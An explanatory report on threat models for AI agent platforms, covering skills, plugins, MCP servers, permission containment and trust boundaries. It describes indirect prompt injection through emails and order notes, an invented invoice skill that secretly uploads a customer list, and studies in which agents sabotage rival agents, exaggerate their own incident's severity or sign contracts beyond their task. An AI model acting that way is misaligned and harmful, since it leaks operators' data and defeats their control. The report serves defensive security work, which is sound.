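# Threat model for an AI agent platform: keeping agents, plugins and skills within their declared authority

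## What is an agent platform, and what must its threat model decide?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the outcome, and the model chooses again. An agent platform is the software that runs agents, connects them to mail accounts, chat services, files and outside programs, and applies policy to what they do there. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most advanced models, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its working definition is a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

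OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, lets people talk to their agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Signal or Slack. OpenClaw's *Overview* lists built-in tools that let the agent run shell commands, edit files, control a browser, send messages and schedule work. So the operator (the person or organisation that installs the platform and is responsible for it) has given one program both access to private data and the means to send it elsewhere. In a threat model, the platform's developers write down what they promise to prevent in that situation and whom they trust.

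### One turn of an agent

Suppose the operator sends a chat message asking for a summary of this morning's mail. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes what happens next, and other platforms work similarly.

1. The gateway, the part of the platform that faces the chat channels, checks the sender against an allowlist and assigns the message to a session.
2. The platform assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive. It joins its own base prompt, material from the installed skills, files of standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the new message. On a platform with memory, notes from previous sessions come in here too.
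3. The platform sends the context to the model, together with definitions of the tools the model may ask for. OpenClaw applies its tool policy before this call, so the model never receives the definition of a tool that policy has removed.
4. The model answers with text for the user or with a tool call. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes a tool call as structured output that names a tool and its parameters. In this case it would be a request to read the inbox.
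5. The platform intercepts the request and runs it, perhaps after asking the operator for approval.
6. The result, here the text of every email, goes into the context, and the platform calls the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a plain reply, and the platform saves the transcript. By default, OpenClaw lets a single run last up to 48 hours, so one "turn" can include many tool calls.

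The model executes nothing itself. Ordinary code handles its requests and can block them before any action is taken, which is why the Frontier Model Forum calls the harness (its word for the orchestration software around the model) a natural control point. The last step is awkward because it puts text from anybody who knows the operator's email address into the same context as the operator's own request.

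### Tools, skills, plugins, integrations and MCP servers

People use the words "agent", "plugin" and "skill" loosely, and vendors use them differently. For security, it helps to ask whether each component can change what the model reads, whether it runs code, and whether it holds credentials such as passwords and access tokens.

| Component | Changes what the model reads? | Runs code? | Holds credentials? |
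|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: a function the agent can call | Yes, through its description and its results | Yes, in whichever program provides it | Only through that program |
| Skill: a package of instructions, often with scripts | Yes, its text becomes instructions | If it bundles scripts or tells the agent to run commands | None of its own, but its scripts may reach the agent's |
| Plugin: code that extends the platform | Yes, it may rewrite the prompt itself | Yes, often inside the platform's process | Often, and it may reach the platform's |
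| Integration: a connection to an outside service | Yes, it brings in messages and documents | Yes, the connector's own code | Usually, for the account it connects |
| MCP server: a program offering tools and data through a common protocol | Yes, through tool descriptions, data and results | Yes, on the same machine or a remote one | Usually, for the service behind it |

A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, a format that comes from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains how skills load. At startup, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. When the model judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the whole file, then any further files it needs. A skill may also include scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills*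 (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a script's source code never enters the context; the model gets only the output. What the script can access depends on where it runs. On Anthropic's hosted service, a skill runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, network and processes code can reach. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the same skill runs with the user's full local privileges unless the user turns on isolation.

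OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* describes native plugins as code that OpenClaw loads into its own process, where they can register tools, chat channels, web routes and background services. They can also register hooks, which are functions that the platform calls at fixed points in a turn. One hook adds text to the prompt just before submission, and another intercepts the parameters of a tool call. A malicious plugin can act without going through the model, while a malicious skill has to manipulate the model or get one of its scripts run.

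Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application (here, the agent platform) keeps the full conversation, enforces policy and handles consent. It opens a separate client for each server, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

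That isolation protects the conversation from the servers, but it does much less to protect the servers from one another. Results from all of them can land in one model's context, so a sentence returned by a weather server can prompt a call to the mail server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project concluded on its blog in March that, because users routinely combine tools from several servers, the risk depends on the whole session and cannot be determined from any single server.

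### Why prompt injection is possible at all

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in an agent's input to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the operator's. The attacker can send the text to the agent (direct injection) or leave it in a web page, document or tool output for the agent to fetch (indirect injection). The Frontier Model Forum gives the standard example, in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. This attack can succeed even when all six steps above work correctly, because the operator asked the platform to read the mail and the agent legitimately has the tool that forwards it.

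Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and mostly solved it. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this because, as Li and colleagues put it, the template and the values travel through distinct channels, so the database can never reinterpret a value as part of the query. A language model has only one channel, so the system prompt, the skill, the user's request and a stranger's email all arrive as one sequence of tokens, from which the model predicts what comes next.

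*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviews the usual defences: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, and marking for the model which part is data. It argues that all of them impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that another party induces it to misuse. The post also warns that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection can be (reported in December by Security Boulevard, *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead*, 2025).

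"May never" is a judgement about a technology and has not been proven. Training and classifiers can lower an attacker's success rate, but an attacker who can send one email can send a thousand, so a filter that usually works is a poor basis for a promise. OpenClaw's developers seem to agree. The platform wraps fetched content in randomly generated markers and adds a security notice for the model, but its *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, organised around a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, still rates the remaining risk as high because the model may ignore the wrapper.

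Memory can make the problem outlast the email. If the agent saves a planted sentence as a note, the platform will feed that sentence back to the model in later sessions.

### An early warning from ChatGPT plugins

The worry predates today's platforms and applied to the third-party plugins that OpenAI introduced to ChatGPT in March 2023. Those plugins were remote web services, closer to a present-day MCP server than to code running inside a platform. Each had a manifest containing one description for people and another for the model. ChatGPT loaded the model's description into the context, and the model chose a plugin and filled in the parameters. The plugin's reply came back as text for the model to interpret. An attacker could therefore try to influence the model through either the description or the reply.

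Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined 268 of these plugins as they stood on June 6, 2023. They read the manifests and interface specifications, and when a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it and tried the feature. They found behaviour that could be used to harvest user data in 35 plugins, to hijack a user's account on another service in 27, and to take over the language model's session in six. They did not claim that the plugins were malicious. One plugin could take over the session through instructions in its own description. A different plugin, meant for managing servers, asked users for their passwords or private keys.

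OpenAI answered that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues posed a risk to users, plugins and the platform. The disagreement seems to be partly about facts, but much of it is about what the platform was supposed to protect. Neither side pointed to an agreed statement that could have settled it.

Li and colleagues now present ChatGPT plugins as a secure predecessor. They are right that a plugin's code ran on its vendor's servers, never on the user's machine, and that its manifest fixed the operations the model could request. But they also rate the design as sound on separating instructions from data and on review before publication. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the fact that a plugin could hijack the session through its description, or with the review process that Iqbal and colleagues called frail. OpenAI shut plugins down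 in April 2024. Local MCP servers and skills brought third-party code onto the user's computer.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model identifies the assets worth protecting, which on an agent platform are private files, credentials, other users' records, and control over the agent's actions. It then describes the adversaries and what they can do, states its assumptions, draws trust boundaries, and ends with the security objectives the platform promises to meet.

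A threat model must limit what the adversary can do, because no platform could keep its promises against an adversary who can do anything. Li and colleagues give a good example for skills. Their adversary may publish skills under any identity, alter a skill after people have installed it, and control whatever a skill downloads while running. The adversary cannot modify the language model, break cryptography, or compel anyone to install a particular skill. The threat model excludes flaws in the operating system and defects in the agent software. Writing these assumptions down is useful largely because readers can then dispute them.

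A trust boundary is a line where data or requests need checking because the other side is not trusted. OpenClaw defines five: at the chat channels, between sessions, at tool execution, around external content, and at ClawHub, its marketplace for skills. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, written for a layer that enforces policy on agents, defines four: between humans and agents, between one agent and another, between agents and tools, and between agents and the systems that build and release software. The lists differ partly because they cover different kinds of products.

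Boundaries on the same map can differ greatly in strength, even when the diagram shows them as boxes of the same size. At OpenClaw's tool boundary, a container can confine the code whatever the model tries to do. The external-content boundary relies on the markers and the notice, which work if the model heeds them. This makes it a heuristic check, which catches some bad actions but will not reliably stop an adversary.

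Components on the trusted side must work correctly because nothing checks them. They make up the trusted computing base, the set of all components whose failure or malice would defeat the security objective. This set is often larger than people expect. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an entry in a database of security advisories, records that OpenClaw plugins run in-process and count as trusted code, so each new plugin enlarges the base. The language model is also part of the base whenever an objective holds only if the model does not follow a stranger's instructions.

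### From threats to objectives: the Common Criteria method

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating IT products, give security engineers a systematic way to turn threats into objectives. The engineers start with a "security problem definition" made up of threats, organisational policies and assumptions. Each threat describes an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. They then write objectives that together solve the problem, and divide them between the product and its operational environment, meaning the machine it runs on, the people who run it and the network around it.

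Next comes tracing. Every objective must trace back to at least one threat, policy or assumption, which weeds out decorative promises. Every threat, policy and assumption must have at least one objective tracing to it, which exposes gaps. Objectives for the product may not trace to assumptions, because assumptions concern the environment only. A written justification then has to show that achieving the objectives would really counter each threat. Countering need not mean abolishing: making an attack harder counts, and so does limiting its effects through backups or timely detection. If all the objectives hold, the problem as defined is solved. (As defined! The standard treats the problem definition as axiomatic, so a threat that never made it into the definition cannot count against the product's objectives.)

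Two rules especially constrain agent platforms. First, authors may make assumptions about the environment but never about the product's own behaviour, because evaluators take assumptions as true and never test them. Second, a third-party component without available evaluation evidence counts as part of the environment, with an explicit objective that it works as intended.

In the malicious email example, the threat agent is anyone who can write to the inbox, the asset is the operator's private mail, and the adverse action is sending it to an outsider. One objective for the platform would be to deliver private mail only to recipients the operator has approved. An objective for the environment would be that the operator keeps the list of approved recipients correct. Under the method, if the model is part of the product, the developers cannot assume that it ignores instructions it finds in emails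 and have to produce evidence that it does. If the model is somebody else's service, they may place it in the environment and assume that it works as intended. The security claim then depends on the model ignoring such instructions, which the NCSC doubts any model can fully do.

Developers face the same choice with plugins and skills. If they treat an installed plugin as part of the environment, the platform's guarantees hold only if the plugin behaves properly. If they list its author among the threat agents, the platform has to contain the plugin, which is very hard when the plugin's code is loaded into the platform's own process. People are part of the environment too. Microsoft lists among its residual risks policies that are valid but too permissive, human approvers who decide badly under time pressure, and outside tools that behave unsafely within their allowed scope. Operators have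 to manage these risks, and they can only do so if the threat model states that they are responsible for them.

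## What exactly does the security objective promise?

The central security objective of an agent platform is that no component exceeds its declared authority or exposes protected data. Declared authority is the set of actions and data that someone has stated, in a manifest, policy or grant, that a component may use. Protected data, such as credentials, private files and other users' records, is data that only named recipients may receive. A tester can't check this objective without also knowing whose statement counts, what to record as the component's behaviour, and how to compare the two.

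### The containment condition

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, gives a rule for the comparison. It uses three symbols:

- P_decl is the set of permissions that a plugin p declares.
- B(p) is the plugin's behaviour at runtime, as a set of operations.
- π(o) is the set of permissions that an operation o requires. Ge treats permissions as tools, so π(o) is a set of tools.

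The plugin violates the objective when

⋃ π(o) ⊈ P_decl, with the union taken over every o in B(p).

The security objective is violated if any of the operations needed even one permission that is missing from the declaration.

Ge defines an attack this way, and adds that the malicious plugin also does its legitimate job, so the agent cannot tell it from an honest one. A threat model can leave that part out, because a badly written plugin that reads files it never declared breaks the same promise as a malicious one, and the containment test doesn't require guessing the plugin's intentions.

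The test requires a list intended as a limit. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), the optional "allowed-tools" field in the Agent Skills format lists tools that may run without asking, and in at least one major agent, tools left off the list remain callable. The field is therefore unsuitable as P_decl, despite its name.

### An invented invoice skill

In this invented example, a small wholesaler installs a skill that sends invoices. The skill's author has declared four permissions: orders.read, contacts.read, invoices.write and mail.send. The operator asks the agent to invoice one customer, Harbour Bakery, for October, and the skill does the following.

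| Operation | Permissions it needs | Declared? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the bakery's October orders | orders.read | Yes |
| Look up the bakery's billing address | contacts.read | Yes |
| Write the invoice | invoices.write | Yes |
| Upload the customer list to a web server | contacts.read, web.post | web.post is missing |
| Email the invoice to the bakery | mail.send | Yes |

The union contains five permissions and the declaration only four, so this run breaks the declaration. The upload shows why π returns a set, because the skill may read the contacts but may not post them anywhere. The bakery still gets a correct invoice, so the operator has no obvious reason to look for a problem.

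One run like this is enough to show that the skill exceeds its declaration, but clean runs prove much less, because the script might upload the list only on Fridays. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, therefore asks a verifier to produce either a machine-checkable certificate that the skill stays within its declaration in every session the platform admits, or an example of a session in which it does not. The method treats the skill's scripts separately from the model's behaviour. The scripts are ordinary programs, so an analyser can compute an upper limit on their effects without running them. No analyser can do that for the model, so the platform has to intercept each tool call and reject the undeclared ones.

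Metere's condition also counts every capability that appears in the session's record, including those in calls that the platform denied, while Ge's definition covers only operations that a plugin performs. If the platform had blocked the upload, the wholesaler's customer list would be safe, but the run would still fail Metere's test. Both choices are reasonable, since an operator can use Ge's definition to check whether an undeclared operation happened and Metere's condition to check whether anything attempted one.

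"Anything" is accurate there because the record contains every tool call the model requested, whatever prompted it. If a stranger's email had led the model to request the upload, the skill would fail because of someone else's instructions. Assigning blame correctly would require knowing which text the model was following, which is hard to establish.

Neither version penalises a skill for declaring too much, so a skill that declares every permission on the platform passes automatically. Metere accepts this, arguing that excess declarations are visible and operators can compare them with the record afterwards, but this helps only if operators do so. A more detailed permission vocabulary makes excess declarations easier to spot. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) pairs each resource with one of four access levels (none, read, write and admin),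 so permission to read the contacts does not cover editing them.

### A run that stays inside the declaration

Now suppose the author removes the upload and the operator makes the same request. This time, someone has typed a note into the bakery's latest order saying that billing has moved and asking for invoices to be sent to a new address. The agent looks up the orders and the contact, and the model reads the note along with the orders. The agent then writes the invoice and emails it to the new address. These operations need exactly the four declared permissions, so the containment condition holds even though a stranger now has the bakery's prices and order history.

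Metere's version also passes this run. Each entry in the record pairs a capability with a value, such as a host or a file path, but the containment test compares only the capabilities.

The other half of the objective does catch the mistake. For each item of protected data, the operator writes down who may receive it, and a run fails if anyone else does. The October invoice may go to the bakery's billing contact and to nobody else. (Applying this rule is harder when the model has summarised the data or mixed it with something else, and then the platform has to track how data flows through the agent.)

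The agent in this run is a confused deputy, the kind of program to which the NCSC compared language models. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing information.

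Every check worked as designed. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence for SYSX, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write. It should have written the debugging output under the user's authority, which did not cover the billing file, but the operating system applied the licence instead.

The invoice agent has the same problem. The operator gave it permission to send mail and a stranger supplied the address, but the mail service receives a single request from an agent that is allowed to send mail. A component exceeds its authority when it performs an operation it has no permission for, as in the upload. It misuses its authority when it performs a permitted operation in a way that whoever granted the permission did not intend. Misuse suits attackers because it requires no extra privileges.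 *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about malicious skills, where an attacker can rely on the authority that the user has already delegated to the agent.

Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities, in a stricter sense than Metere's. Such a capability is a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. It would never look up a file by name, so a user without access to the billing file could not point the compiler at it. Similarly, the platform could replace the invoice agent's general permission to send mail with a handle that sends only to Harbour Bakery's billing contact. The planted note might still mislead the model, but the handle would have no field for the new address.

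With permissions like that, Ge's condition works again. If P_decl contains "send mail to the address on file", then an email to the stranger requires a permission outside P_decl, and the run fails the condition, as it should. Whether an action exceeds authority or misuses it therefore depends on how specific the permissions are. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes capability gating, which checks which tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which checks whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. A tool's schema can reject a malformed account number, but not a well-formed one that belongs to a thief. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three agent toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three gate capabilities by default, but none comes with a deterministic check on the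 values in each call.

The word "authority" can also mislead. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes it from permission. A program's permissions cover what it may do to objects it can access directly, while its authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs that cooperate with it. A text-only skill may have no permissions, but if an agent with access to a mailbox follows the text, the skill's author has considerable authority over that mailbox. An objective that limits only components' permissions therefore promises much less than one that limits their authority.

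### Whose statement of authority counts?

The invoice skill's author had never heard of the bakery when publishing the skill, so could not have put the bakery's address in the declaration. Somebody else has to supply that limit. In a threat model, "authority" could mean what the component's author declared, what the operator granted, or what the current task calls for, and these meanings lead to quite different promises.

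| Reading of authority | What the platform promises | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Component's declaration | The skill uses nothing that its author did not list | Padded lists, and misuse of listed permissions |
| Operator's grant | No component goes beyond what this deployment allows | Permitted actions that nobody asked for |
| Current task | The agent does only what this request calls for | Harm done within the task, and requests with unclear limits |

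A declaration is most useful before installation, when an operator can compare two skills or run an analyser on their scripts. But Ge notes that these declarations are self-reported, with no independent check that the plugin's behaviour matches them.

An operator can use what it knows about its business to limit a grant. The wholesaler might allow the agent to email only existing customers, which would have kept the invoice from the stranger, but the agent could still have sent Harbour Bakery's invoice to a rival bakery that also buys from the wholesaler. Grants in common use are often even less specific. Many online services give software access through OAuth 2.0, a standard that expresses permissions as "scopes". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a scope such as files.read does not specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents or the permitted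 recipients, and does not expire when the task is finished.

A hypothetical case in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) shows that even a careful grant of authority can leave gaps. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may fall within the agent's payment limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which has legal consequences, and nobody assigned the agent that task.

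This case involves no attacker, planted text or leak of protected data. If "authority" means the operator's grant, the agent has met the objective. The renewal is a violation only if "authority" is limited to the task. OpenAI recommends limiting authority to the task and adding an independent approval step, so that the agent can pay routine invoices on its own but must refer new commitments to a person.

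*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines the task reading with two sets. P contains every action the system permits, and D, a subset of P, contains the actions the instructions assign to the agent. A violation is any action in P but outside D that changes something. The subscription renewal fits this definition.

Kanchi argues that organisations cannot shrink P to equal D at scale, because they set permissions by role and change them slowly, while work assignments change by the hour. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) nevertheless proposes assembling a fresh set of permissions for each task from the user's intent, the workflow's instructions, the tools' schemas and the runtime environment, none of which may widen what the user has authorised. Kanchi's objection seems strongest where people would have to write the permissions by hand. Software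 that derives them from the request might adapt quickly enough, if it interprets the request correctly.

If nothing enforces the task boundary, whether an agent stays within it depends on the model and on how the software presents the agent's options. Kanchi gave pairs of agents separate software releases to prepare on shared machinery, where each agent could cancel the other's jobs. In the main experiment, with three models, no agent interfered when the interface did not list the other agent's jobs as an option, even though the tool for interfering was always available. When the interface listed the action and stated its payoff, and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, interfered in none of 100 runs.

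### Can anyone test the task reading?

The task reading comes closest to what operators actually want, but it is also the hardest to check. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, explain why. The same command to delete the same file can be a legitimate clean-up or an attack, depending on who asked for it and why. They require four properties to hold at once:

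- Task alignment: the agent pursues an objective that the user authorised.
- Action alignment: each action serves that objective.
- Source authorisation: the instructions that the agent follows come from an authenticated source.
- Data isolation: information crosses no boundary that the permissions forbid.

The planted billing address fails source authorisation. The subscription renewal involves no untrusted source, but it arguably fails task alignment. Siu and colleagues define "oracle functions" for checking these properties while an agent runs. One of them identifies the inputs that led to a given action. The functions specify what a checker would need to know, but perfect implementations may not exist.

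Testers can avoid some of this difficulty by fixing the answers in advance. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 286 test tasks a contract containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and one or more specific actions that fall outside it. The test environment leaves those actions technically possible, and an agent fails if it takes any of them, even if it completes the task. Agents failed in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, they overstepped about as often when the forbidden action did no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), so a benchmark that counted only harmful actions would have missed much of the overstepping.

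A contract of this kind covers only the actions its writers thought to list. That is fine for a benchmark but awkward for a live platform, where the next request could be anything. Ge concedes that nobody can fully list the authorised actions for a task described in ordinary language, and falls back on a heuristic, using a second model to check whether each risky call is consistent with the request.

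People also disagree about where the boundary lies. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked three computer science students to judge 156 scenarios in which an agent might act immediately or stop first, for example to ask permission. Their agreement on whether the agent should act was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of .543, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some scenarios came in pairs that differed only in whether the user had requested the action. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting after the user has asked it either to move the meeting or only to review calendar conflicts. Across such pairs, 80.6% of votes were for acting when the user had requested the action, and 52.8% when the user had not.

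Three students are a small sample, but the study also offers a useful contrast in which Pochampally gave three models an explicit written policy and they followed it with 97.3% to 100% balanced accuracy. Models seem able to respect a stated boundary. So a platform that promises to keep agents within their task needs a way for operators to state limits, at least for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

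Even when the boundary is perfectly clear, an agent can still misuse the authority it has. In another of Kanchi's simulations, two agents each handle one security incident and compete for the same escalation slot. An agent can delay its rival by tampering with the rival's incident, which is outside its assignment, or it can stay within its assignment and exaggerate the severity of its own incident. Kanchi tested two defences, a fixed rule checker and a model acting as judge. Both blocked all the tampering, but neither detected the exaggeration.

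### Why the goal needs two sides

A platform could satisfy every condition so far by refusing to run anything. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) rules this out with a two-part protection goal. A malicious skill's harmful effect must not happen, and the defence must not prevent the intended effect of the skill's benign twin, a counterpart without the attack. The second part alone would also be trivial to satisfy, because a platform could allow every skill.

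A claim to stop nearly all malicious skills means little without the share of benign skills that are also withheld. When Gao and colleagues tested SkillSpector, a scanner from Nvidia, it let through only 1.7% of the malicious skills but withheld 53.3% of the benign ones.

Each of the 60 test pairs, drawn from published collections, contains a malicious skill and a benign twin. Some pairs consist of an ordinary skill and a copy with a known attack inserted, while others match a malicious skill with a benign one of the same name. Both twins get the same task, permissions and simulated environment, so a defence cannot succeed just by being strict about everything.

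The pairs also require testers to define harm precisely. In one example, a skill drafts a report and mails it to the recipient named in the task. The malicious version does the same, then mails a file of credentials to the same recipient. A rule about recipients would have protected the bakery's invoice, but it would not stop the second email here, because both messages go to an approved address. Gao and colleagues therefore check that every outgoing message goes to the task's recipient, that its content passes a test for what the task is supposed to deliver, and that the total sent so far stays within the task's limit. For the wholesaler, these checks would allow one email to the bakery's billing contact, containing a valid October invoice for the bakery.

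On benign tasks, the defence must not prevent the useful effect, but it doesn't have to guarantee it. Even with no defence, the agents delivered the required output in only 66.7% of benign runs, so a fair test compares the defended agent with the same agent undefended.

For the invoice skill, the one-sentence objective could then become four statements:

1. No operation in any run needs a permission outside the four that the author declared.
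2. No invoice reaches anyone except the billing contact on file for the customer it names.
3. The agent sends only the invoices that the operator asked for, once each, and changes nothing else in outside systems.
4. When nobody has planted anything in the order notes, invoices arrive as often as they would without the defences.

A single bad run is enough to refute any of the first three. The fourth requires many runs, with the defences on and off.

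## Who is trusted, and who is not?

When developers call a party trusted in a threat model, they mean that the security objective depends on that party behaving well. Suppose the developers of the wholesaler's platform trust the administrator of the machine it runs on. A dishonest administrator can then read every invoice, but this doesn't count as a failure of the platform, because its developers never promised protection from administrators. An untrusted party may be honest, but the platform has to meet its security objective even if that party isn't.

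The developers of three personal agent platforms have written down whom they trust. OpenClaw has two such statements, the *Security trust model* and the longer, more detailed *Security Policy*. The *Hermes Agent Security Policy* covers Hermes Agent, a similar personal agent from the AI company Nous Research. The third platform, IronClaw, is a rewrite of OpenClaw in Rust, and NEAR AI's *IronClaw* presents it as more security-minded than the original. IronClaw (2026) lists four trust boundaries in a reference on network security.

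*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower approach, out-of-band policy enforcement (OBPE), which puts a proxy between an agent and the services it uses. The proxy checks each request before the service receives it and each response before the model does.

| Party | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | IronClaw | OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
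| Operator | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, as owner of the data policy |
| Host and its administrators | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted; assumes a single-user machine | Trusted |
| Platform code | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, except inside job containers | Trusted, including the proxy |
| Model | Not trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Model provider | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
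| People who message the agent | Allowed senders share the agent's authority | Allowed callers are equally trusted | Webhook senders must prove they know a secret | Not trusted |
| Fetched content | Not trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Memory files | Trusted | The operator's identity file is trusted | Not listed | Not trusted, as part of the prompt |
| MCP servers | Not listed | The operator decides; untrusted ones call for full isolation | Address trusted | Trusted to execute requests; their text is not trusted |
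| Other tenants | Need their own gateway | Need their own agent instance | Outside the single-user model | Not trusted; the proxy must keep them apart |

All four designs trust the operator and the host, and none trusts the model. They differ most in how much they trust message senders, MCP servers and memory.

### The operator, the host and the platform's own code

Trusting the operator means that the platform obeys the operator's configuration, even when it is unwise. OpenClaw has a family of settings whose names begin with "dangerously", and its developers do not consider it a vulnerability when switching one on weakens the defaults. A platform can identify the operator only by a credential. Some of OpenClaw's web endpoints give full operator access to anyone who presents a single shared token or password.

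OBPE divides the operator's job between data policy owners and agent builders. A data policy owner is responsible for a data source and sets the most that any agent may do with it, and agent builders can only tighten that limit. The design can therefore tolerate a careless agent builder, but it relies completely on the policy owner. Millstone and colleagues exclude malicious policy authors from their threat model. They also point out that software can find conflicting rules in a policy but cannot tell whether the rules match what the organisation wanted.

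No platform can defend against the administrator of its host machine, who can read its files and replace its code, so all four designs treat the host as trusted. OpenClaw's developers treat anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration folder as a trusted operator. Nous Research uses the term "trust envelope" for the resources an operator implicitly grants the agent by running it, typically everything the operator's own account can access. IronClaw's developers assume the machine has one user and do not defend the web gateway against other people logged in to the machine.

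That assumption can create work for the operator. On Linux, the IronClaw service that hands jobs and credentials to containers listens on every network interface, because containers can't reach it through the machine's private loopback address. A random token for each job protects the service, but IronClaw's developers also advise using a firewall to block outside access to it. Without the firewall, the host is less secure than the threat model assumes.

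The usual worry about the platform's own code is that it omits something. OBPE needs a "connector" that translates raw traffic into objects a policy can refer to, such as an issue and its fields. If the connector leaves out a field, no policy can govern it. OpenClaw had a comparable gap until version 2026.4.23. An advisory from OpenClaw (2026) describes a tool that let the agent change the gateway's configuration, except for settings on a hand-written list. The developers kept adding settings but did not keep the list up to date. A manipulated model could have changed how the platform ran commands or forwarded credentials, and the change would have survived a restart. The developers replaced the list with a short list of settings the agent may change, and the platform now rejects changes to any others.

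Only the owner could use that tool, which would normally lower the severity of such a flaw. The developers kept the rating at "high" because they do not treat the AI model as a trusted principal in their security model.

### Why the model is not a trusted principal

A principal is a party to which a system assigns an identity and rights. When someone starts an ordinary program, the operating system gives it that person's rights and treats its requests as theirs. An agent's model works for the operator in much the same way, so it would be natural to treat its requests as the operator's too.

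Prompt injection is possible because the operator's words and a stranger's reach the model in the same context, so a tool call may carry out the wishes of either. Trusting the model would in effect add everyone who can email the operator to the trusted computing base. This is also why the owner-only restriction on OpenClaw's configuration tool did so little, since the model wrote the parameters even when the owner started the conversation.

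Nous Research takes this reasoning furthest. Its policy recognises only the operating system as a security boundary against an adversarial model. It classes approval prompts, output filters and tool allowlists inside the agent's process as heuristics, because they examine text that an attacker may have influenced. OpenClaw, by contrast, counts tool policy and approvals among its security boundaries, alongside sandboxing. IronClaw assumes that the containers running users' jobs are adversarial. A compromised container should not be able to reach another job, leak secrets or get onto the host's network.

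The defaults fit this position poorly, because on a default installation of OpenClaw or Hermes an untrusted model can use most of the operator's rights. OpenClaw ships with its sandbox off, and on a gateway with a single trusted operator it runs shell commands on the host without asking for approval. Its developers describe this as intentional. Hermes also runs commands directly on the host by default, although Nous Research's *Security* describes a check that sends suspicious ones to a second model or to the user. Nous Research's policy places anyone who combines the default setup with untrusted input, such as inbound email or the open web, outside the supported security posture, even though reading email is a large part of what people want a personal agent for.

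### Errors with no attacker present

The objective has to hold even when there is no attacker. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises the issues in one engineering project, using a credential that can read many projects. A person with that credential would open a few records and choose what to copy, but an agent can read every record it can reach and put all the text in its context. If one record contains a password, an ordinary later step, such as posting the summary, may expose the password to people who should not have it, even though every request the service receives is valid.

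Millstone and colleagues therefore treat the agent as untrusted whether the cause is an attack, a model failure or "ordinary task pursuit". That seems right, because the harm is the same in each case and a record of tool calls doesn't show what prompted them.

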